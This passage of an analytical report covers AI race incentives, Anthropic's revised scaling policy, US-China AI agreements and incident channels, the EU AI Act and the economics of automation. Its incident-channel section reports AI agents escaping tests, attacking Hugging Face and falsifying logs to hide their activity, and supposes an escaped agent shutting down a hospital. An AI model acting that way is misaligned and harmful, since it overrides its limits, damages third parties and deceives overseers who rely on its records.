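The model has a single winner, and how safely the losers develop AI doesn't affect the outcome. This fits a technology that gives whoever gets it first control over everyone else, but it fits less well if AI spreads to many developers, as Casper expects.

In the model, safety is also purely a disadvantage to developers. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *AI arms race*, objected that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying that responsible practices attract recruits and that other companies copy a practice once they hear that candidates turned them down for lacking it. He calls this a race to the top. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company that pulls others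 towards better practice also pulls them towards building superintelligence sooner. Both effects can be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Real people may not play the equilibrium. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits the version of the model in which teams know only their own capability, because weaker teams take fewer precautions in that version. But a game with simple options differs greatly from decisions in a company with a board, investors and employees who can resign.

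A team's incentive to be careful also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes another race in which safe teams are slower and pay more, but the risk falls only on the team that ignored the precautions. This gives each team a selfish reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when rivals would bear part of the harm.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much sharing the hazard discourages companies from slowing down, compared with the chance of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's model, a disaster at any company destroys the future profits of all of them, and arriving early improves a company's chance of the prize without guaranteeing it. With three companies under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for profits arriving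 a month later. A company choosing alone requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Of the extra 8 points, 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 because a delay hurts its chance of the prize.

| Case | Months to get through the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 | 75% |
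| Four companies race | 15 | 81% |
| A common rule that allows at most a year's delay | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule without that limit | 69 | 6% |

These percentages are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three companies would race at that speed. The calculation shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be for companies to race that fast, but gives no evidence that it is that strong. It also leaves out what customers lose when AI arrives later.

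The comparison between kinds of rule is more useful than the percentages. If one company adopts the common pace alone, the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. Its rivals may slow down a little or speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to the companies' other value. Requiring more safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race. In Gan's model, making every company spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, but the companies use some of the added safety to go faster. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord, which sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

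Gan calculates that if every company published its research findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This seems to conflict with the results of Armstrong and colleagues, but their model concerns companies that know how close their competitors are, which encourages them to cut corners, rather than companies that share their findings. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

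### When cheating stops paying

Suppose rivals agree to hold back, and an inspectorate checks on them. A party that cares only about its own payoff complies when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50, the chance of detection must exceed 20 per cent (10/50) to deter cheating. Doubling the penalty to 100 would halve the required chance to 10 per cent. If a cheat also loses the gain when caught, a chance just above 1 in 6 (about 17 per cent) is enough with the original penalty.

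False accusations raise the threshold. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest party 5 per cent of the time, that party's expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, and the chance of catching a real cheat must then exceed 25 per cent to deter cheating. If a state believes that finishing first in secret would be worth 200, a penalty of 50 won't deter it even when detection is certain. Inspectors also have to detect cheating early, because a state that had already gained a decisive advantage could ignore the penalty.

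Inspections can work without penalties in the assurance game, because each side holds back once it has good evidence that the other is doing so, but in the prisoner's dilemma they must be backed by a penalty. A national regulator can impose one on a company through the courts, but no court can impose one on the United States or China.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They think this might buy time but see two serious weaknesses. If projects became good at resisting sabotage and hacking, only missiles would be left as a threat, and a state that attacked a data centre on a mistaken suspicion might start a war. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let developers work without the large buildings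 that are easy to target.

### What the rivals did in 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version committed the company, regardless of what anyone else did, to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge in February, citing a collective action problem. The company argued that if one developer paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the field's pace, and the developer that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were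 "blazing ahead".

An appendix to the new policy contains pledges that depend on rivals:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can contain the risk, it will at least match their level of safety, and delay until it does.
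- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The list contains no promise to delay when the race is close and at least one rival is careless, which is the situation the company gave as its reason for changing the policy. Races are also usually close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's own estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

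In an assurance game, a conditional pledge is a sensible strategy, but it requires evidence about the other players, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough. If every company made the same pledge, each could wait for proof from the rest. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, more sharply criticizes a June pledge to slow down if every rival did too, saying Anthropic would never have to keep it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people had relied on the older pledge that Anthropic dropped, and that breaking it made later coordination between companies and governments harder, which corresponds to a lower *p* in the second table.

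By September Amodei was arguing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies across the industry must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), reported that Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. This may help rivals trust each other, but neither company had promised the other a particular speed.

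On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that this is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone. One would expect this gap in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company can accept a much longer wait if its rivals must wait too. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes it as a proposal for flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Meanwhile, Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count.

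Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could confirm the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blog does concede one piece of evidence. Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. This is an example of the compliance condition, with securities law providing the penalty. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose on the day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, though an index provider was adding the stock that afternoon and index funds had to buy it. Investors may also have thought six weeks was too short to matter.

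Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. When AI companies appealed for caution, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). In September, China accepted an incident channel and further talks, but no limit on pace. Amodei himself calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Some American legislators disagree, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

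### Whether "race" is the right word

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing to AGI only if it makes its decisions about AI mainly out of a wish to get there first. In July 2025 they didn't think any country was doing this, because governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were giving away the weights of many frontier models. They also cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no support for the idea that China was in such a race, either in public statements or in the available evidence on investment.

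This objection is stronger for states than for companies. Karpf, who distrusts Amodei's motives, still describes the industry as racing for market share and investors' money, and the companies in Gan's account compete only for a commercial prize. Without a finish line, companies may have even less reason to stop, because they can always release another model.

The word "race" can also do harm by itself. When officials announce that their country must win, as the American government did in its 2025 AI Action Plan, they tell the other side that restraint is unlikely. In the assurance game above, that could lower *p* below one half, and two countries that both preferred restraint would then race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing also encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation on safety research, and that officials afraid of falling behind might accept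 a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control. Companies also use the word for their own purposes. OpenAI, for instance, has argued against rules on copyrighted training material by saying that they would hurt America in its race with China.

The damage such talk does depends on the payoffs. In an assurance game, it can start a race that neither side wanted. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would race anyway, so more careful language would not change the outcome.

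## What states have agreed on so far

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of advanced AI, to warn each other of dangerous incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither government had agreed to slow its companies down or to let the other inspect them. The European Union has gone further, with a law that lets it fine foreign companies, but only for what they do on the European market.

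| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | United States, China | Exchange views; set up a line for warnings | Nobody | No stated penalty |
| Understanding on military AI (November 2026) | United States, China | Keep people involved in major military decisions | Nobody | No stated penalty |
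| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | 40 experts on the panel; all UN members in the Dialogue | Nothing beyond reports and meetings | Nobody | No penalty |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | About 20 states and the EU | Nothing binding | Nobody | No penalty |
| China's proposed cooperation organisation (2025) | Open to all states | Cooperate on access, rules and standards | No inspectors in the proposal | No penalty in the proposal |
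| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 member states; any company selling in the EU | Test and document models; report serious incidents | European Commission and national authorities | Fines; orders to withdraw a model |

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May they established a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, where officials from both governments meet regularly. Both boards began operating when Xi visited Washington in September.

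The AI arrangements date from the Washington visit. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. They also "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents, so it had been promised but not yet set up. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, along with faster work on military crisis communications.

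The fact sheet gave no starting date and didn't define what each side would tell the other, as the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. It also didn't name the agencies that would run the channel or the incidents that would call for its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the preparatory talks, had said that officials were discussing uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by groups outside either government. These are relatively easy subjects for rivals because neither government gains from damage caused by a runaway agent or a criminal gang.

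The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, expected the next meeting to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. More than six weeks after the Washington summit, he still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

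Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules destroyed trillions of dollars of value. His language had softened since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails. But he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and three days before the meeting his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

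The two presidents plan to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. They are expected to decide on the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce there, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, so they will have to divide their time between trade and AI. The G20 as a whole may contribute little. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that the United States, as host, had hollowed out the group's agenda.

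### Humans in military decisions

The most specific result from Shenzhen is the understanding on military AI, which Bessent described in a television interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

Those two sentences set different standards. A ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order would break a rule covering "any" military decision but might comply with one covering only "major" actions. The governments would also have to decide how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour satisfies the words of the agreement but has only 18 seconds to judge each one. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that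 neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

The Chinese account is more general. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This covers civilian AI as well as weapons, and doesn't specify who approves a strike.

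An earlier agreement is better documented. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries of the meeting, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more kinds of force, but so far its details come mainly from one American official's description.

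The understanding would be difficult to check, because a country under attack can see a missile but can't tell whether a person or a program approved the launch. It may still hold for decisions that could start a war, since each leader has a selfish reason not to leave those to a machine. It will be harder to keep in battle, where the side that waits for human approval may lose to the side that doesn't. Both countries are preparing for that kind of fighting, and in September the American defence secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two bills introduced in June would protect human judgment and accountability in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed either.

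### What an incident channel needs in order to work

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into the network of a Chinese hospital. Officials in Beijing see what looks like an attack from American computers, and the hospital shuts down. An incident channel would let American officials tell them it was an accident and explain how to stop the agent.

American officials can't send that warning unless they know about the accident. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at a consulting firm, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law already requires such reports. Developers must tell the state within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, but otherwise they generally have 15 days, which is much too long when another government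 is deciding whether it is under attack.

The company may not know what its agents have done either. If the July attack had hit a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, and OpenAI had told Washington as soon as it identified its own agents as the likely source, the warning would have reached Beijing nine days late. Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI did. A victim's government may likewise be the first to know something is wrong, so it needs to be able to ask questions through the channel. A duty to report won't help much unless companies monitor their agents closely enough to detect incidents.

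The two governments then have to agree on a threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

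In a hypothetical year, agents might gain unauthorized access 400 times and do serious harm in 4 of those cases. Triolo's trigger would then produce more than one message a day, but only 1 in 100 would involve serious harm, and officials might stop reading them carefully. A threshold of serious harm would produce only four messages that year, but each would arrive after the damage was done. The governments could combine the two by exchanging a routine list every week and reserving the urgent line for agents that are still active or have entered a critical system. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

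Triolo thinks the channel would probably also need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They would need permission in advance to respond, because political leaders may cut off contact during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, but China declined.

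Finally, the people who receive a warning have to decide whether to believe it. Sisson divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks, and a deliberate attacker has good reason to call the attack an accident. Suppose Beijing initially thinks the two explanations equally likely. It expects Washington to send a warning in 90 per cent of real accidents, and to send a false one in 30 per cent of attacks. After a warning arrives, the chance that it was an accident is

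(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

If Beijing expected attackers to send the message just as often as honest officials, the chance would stay at 0.5 and the warning would provide no evidence. Lying is harder when the message includes details that Beijing can check, such as which computers the agent used, when it got in and how to shut it down. The agents' own records may not be enough, because the Hugging Face agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

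But the same details could expose a security hole that the receiving government might use elsewhere, or reveal how a company's newest model works. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree to use what they receive only to deal with the incident, and to show it only to people who need it for that purpose. Without such protection, companies will be tempted to report as little as the law allows, and governments to pass on even less.

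After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states negotiated a convention that obliges a country to notify others promptly if a radioactive release from a nuclear accident may cross its borders and be significant for their safety. The United States and China both joined it. The convention is a precedent for AI, but software is harder to trace than radiation. Swedish monitors detected the fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow had admitted anything, so the accident was hard to hide. A government that keeps quiet about an AI agent may expect not to be found out.

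### The United Nations and the September call

The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025, neither of which can inspect companies or punish states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but do not recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the subject. Its first sessions are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

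The panel can still be useful, because governments that disagree about the danger find it hard to agree on a remedy. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to a United Nations timeline. But even a panel limited to giving advice met resistance. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

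On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration called "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa and the European Commission. They want companies to test every frontier model before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

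The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observes that it also does not openly propose a slowdown. That probably made it easier to sign, but the countries that matter most, including the United States and China, did not endorse it at its launch. Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not endorse it either, according to Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*.

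Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. He is prepared to put it outside the UN, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it would be a UN body. DCNews' Romanian report *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* says Støre hopes that the G7 group of rich democracies will take up the subject, and the G20 too when Britain chairs it. The atomic agency's inspectors depend on agreements with the countries they visit. An AI agency's inspectors would too, and without the right to enter the United States or China, they could not visit most of the companies that build frontier models.

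The signatories can act without the agreement of the United States or China. They could require independent tests for any model sold in their own markets and share incident reports with each other. These steps would protect fewer people than a global rule.

### What Washington rejects and Beijing proposes

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump was still rejecting global controls on the technology on the eve of Xi's visit in September 2026, according to Newsbomb's *Γιατί η σύνοδος κορυφής Τραμπ-Σι μπορεί να είναι περισσότερο θέαμα παρά ουσία*, a Greek account of a CNN analysis.

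The administration accepts some agreements with foreign governments, and it signed up to the incident channel that same week. It objects to a body in which other countries could outvote the United States or direct American companies. The channel is acceptable to the administration because Washington decides what to disclose and can stop whenever it likes, but this also makes the channel a weak constraint.

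China prefers larger forums. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters provisionally planned for Shanghai. Chinese officials said it would promote joint work on innovation, help poorer countries get access to AI, and coordinate rules and technical standards. The offer of access appeals to countries that build no frontier models and depend on American or Chinese suppliers. An organisation based in China would also give Beijing more influence over the standards those countries adopt. Chatham House sees a wider pattern in which China strengthens its own parallel institutions while the United States withdraws from existing ones.

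The proposal did not include outside inspection of Chinese laboratories. So although China and the United States disagree about whether global AI bodies should exist, both are avoiding any body that could check their own developers.

### European law beyond Europe

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the only arrangement in the table with inspectors and penalties. It is an EU law rather than an agreement with other powers, but it applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It can also cover a foreign company whose AI system runs abroad if people use the results in the EU.

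The strictest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 200-billion-parameter model in the first section, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed this threshold. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk.

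The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is larger. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could therefore be fined up to 600 million. If it saw a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be at most 300 million, so by the compliance condition in the previous section, the fine alone would not deter a breach worth more than that. A company that expected to win a market worth tens of billions might take the risk, though an order to withdraw the model from Europe could cost it more than the fine.

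The Act can affect people outside Europe. A company usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries, so when it finds and fixes a fault for European regulators, it fixes it for everyone. But a company can avoid the law by keeping a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with versions of its Llama model that could process images. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. It is less clear how far the law applies to a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, which is where the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running.

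Supporters had hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which other governments copy European rules. Chatham House finds that this has not yet happened with AI, because many of the governments likely to copy them have given up on hard regulation or moved closer to Washington or Beijing. Within the EU, France and Germany lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the models on which other AI products are built. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties. But Chatham House thinks the code is vulnerable to political pressure because it is contested and non-binding.

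Funding is another weakness. The EU set aside 1 billion euros to implement and enforce the Act. Britain, which has no such law, gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, and Chatham House estimates that the major laboratories spend more than that in a week.

### Are modest agreements worth having?

Chatham House, writing before the September agreements, judged cooperation on AI to be nearly impossible under present conditions. It found that neither the UN nor any other international forum had made substantial progress on governing AI. Most of these forums have no means of enforcement. The UN also seeks consensus, so its most reluctant member can weaken a text until it requires very little. The think tank expects a durable system to emerge only from a crisis, once doing nothing has become clearly worse than cooperating.

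The events of 2026 partly fit that prediction. The leaders who signed the September call cited recent cases of AI systems escaping their tests, and Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The attack may have helped make the call and the channel possible, though officials had other reasons to talk. It did not produce an enforceable rule between states, which by the think tank's reasoning would take a much worse incident.

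Several American specialists still think small steps are worthwhile. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint hard to negotiate. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home.

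A channel can also be worth its cost without restraining anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of one country mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and a serious crisis following, is 2 per cent a year. The chance of at least one such crisis in ten years is then about 18 per cent. If a working channel cut the yearly chance to 1.5 per cent, the ten-year chance would fall to about 14 per cent. The channel needs only a few dozen staff and some secure equipment, so even a much smaller reduction would justify the expense.

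A line for warnings would do little about the race, because it doesn't change what either side gains by racing in the previous section's payoff tables. It might raise each side's confidence in the other a little, since a government that reports an embarrassing accident shows that it is watching its own companies and will sometimes tell the truth about them. Getting caught hiding an accident would lower that confidence. Leaders may also point to the channel as proof that they have dealt with the problem. The CNN analysis warned that the grandeur of the September summit could mislead, and contrasted it with the meetings between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s, which prepared the way for limits on nuclear weapons.

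Those limits also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The hotline didn't cause the later treaty, which depended partly on spy satellites that let each side count the other's missile silos.

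## How the direction of AI research affects whether it replaces workers

None of the arrangements described so far is designed to influence whether companies build AI to replace workers or to assist them. A translation system could pass every safety test and still put translators out of work, because that may be what its buyer wanted. Economists call the replacement of people by machines displacement. Steering means using policy to change which kinds of technology people develop, rather than how fast they develop it.

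The best-known case for steering AI research comes from the Nobel-winning economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They argue that engineers can develop most technologies either to replace people or to extend what people can do, and that incentives determine which. In a 2025 commentary in the Gulf Times, Acemoglu feared that AI was heading towards eliminating jobs endlessly, but he insisted that this was not inevitable.

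### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) illustrates the choice of direction with three AI products that an airline might buy to make maintenance cheaper and more reliable. The first uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell an untrained person which screw to turn. American aircraft mechanics earn a median of $79,000 a year because few people have their training, and an airline with this tool would have no reason to keep paying for trained mechanics. The second product suggests tests to a trained mechanic, who can then diagnose rarer faults. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anybody does yet.

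All three products might use the same underlying AI model. Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Only the third clearly qualifies, since the second may also push down experienced mechanics' pay by letting beginners compete with them.

They think AI is better suited to helping experts than to replacing them. A tool that works unsupervised has to be right almost every time, while a tool that advises a doctor can be useful even if the doctor often has to overrule it. This argument weakens as systems become more reliable. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on short research tasks doubled during 2026, which is a reason to expect that the advantage won't last everywhere, though those tasks are well defined and much expert work isn't.

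### The task model

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed the standard way of analysing this. Their model treats production as a set of tasks, each done by labour or by capital (machines and software). Technology can affect workers in three ways. Automation moves tasks from labour to capital, which reduces labour's share of total income. New tasks that need people restore some of that share. Higher productivity makes the economy larger, which raises demand for both labour and capital.

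Total wages equal labour's share multiplied by output. Suppose automation cuts labour's share from 60 to 55 per cent. For total wages to hold, output must rise by a factor of

60 / 55 ≈ 1.09,

or about 9 per cent. If new tasks brought labour's share back up to 58 per cent, a rise of about 3.4 per cent would be enough.

Whether output rises that much depends on how much cheaper machines are than people. In a simple version of the model, every task receives the same share of spending, and the total supplies of machines and labour are fixed. Let *x* be the cost of using a person divided by the cost of using a machine for the same work, averaged over the newly automated tasks. Moving 5 per cent of all tasks to machines then multiplies output by *x* to the power 0.05.

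| Cost of a person relative to the machine (*x*) | Rise in output | Change in total wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1% | −7% |
| 3 | 6% | −3% |
| 5.7 | 9% | 0% |
| 10 | 12% | +3% |

Workers as a group therefore lose most from mediocre automation, which takes over their tasks but saves little money. Very good automation can leave them better off. The calculation overstates workers' losses in one respect, because it omits the investment that cheap machines encourage, which raises output and wages over time.

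Some workers can also lose a great deal even when total wages hold steady. If robots install electrical cable, a cable installer's training is worth little in their next job. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on a long strike in 2023 when AI threatened to make their storytelling skills less valuable.

In the past, new tasks have done much to offset the replacement of workers. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Data scientists, for example, got their job title in 2008, and by 2024 there were 246,000 of them in the United States, with median earnings of $113,000. But new jobs don't always need scarce skills. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and they paid little because almost anyone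 could learn the work quickly.

### Why companies may automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why companies may not buy tools that extend workers' abilities, even if those tools raise productivity. The simplest is taxes. They cite research by Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera, which found that the United States taxes hiring people much more heavily than investing in software to replace them.

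Suppose a task costs 100 in wages if a worker does it and 110 if a machine does. If the wages are taxed 25 and the machine 5, the employer would pay 125 for the worker and 115 for the machine, so it automates. The company saves 10, but the same work now costs the economy 10 more. This is worse than any row in the table because labour's share and output both fall.

Employers may also want to weaken their workers' bargaining position. For example, a worker might earn 40 but be able to get only 30 elsewhere, because the firm's best product depends on what this worker knows. Replacing the worker with a machine that costs 35 saves the firm 5. But the machine costs society 5 more than the worker's time is worth in the next best job, so the firm's gain comes entirely out of the worker's pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than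 they could elsewhere.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) reach a similar result from a different starting point in *Steering Technological Progress*. In their model, a firm chooses how specialized its production is. Specialization raises productivity, but specialists are hard to replace and can demand higher wages. The firm therefore specializes less than is efficient, giving up some output so that it can pay workers less.

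If customers mostly want AI to cut payroll, developers will build it for that, and start-ups will build what large companies want to buy or acquire. Developers' goals and tests also favor replacing workers. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes doing people's jobs the measure of success. Benchmarks usually test a model working alone, as in Hong's comparison of six models. To find out whether a tool makes nurses better at nursing, a developer would have to test nurses with and without it, which takes longer and costs more. Such tests matter because research has found that some pairings of people with AI do worse than either alone.

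It is uncertain how strong the tilt toward replacing workers is. MIT Sloan describes much of today's corporate AI adoption as an effort to do existing tasks faster, cheaper or with fewer people. Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same view but admit they rely on anecdotes because no authoritative estimates exist.

### When steering is better than redistribution

Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a planner who cared about workers, and could move money between people at no cost, would let firms choose the most productive technology and then share out the proceeds. Steering research makes sense only when such transfers are impossible or wasteful.

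Suppose that, in their automation model, firms left to themselves automate 40 per cent of tasks and output is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. If the planner holds automation at 35 per cent, output falls only to 99.5, with workers getting 64.7 and owners 34.8. The loss is small because firms automate until the machine saves nothing on the last task, so machines have only a slight cost advantage over people on the last few tasks. If the planner instead holds automation at 30 per cent, the cut in automation doubles but the loss roughly quadruples, with output falling to 97.9.

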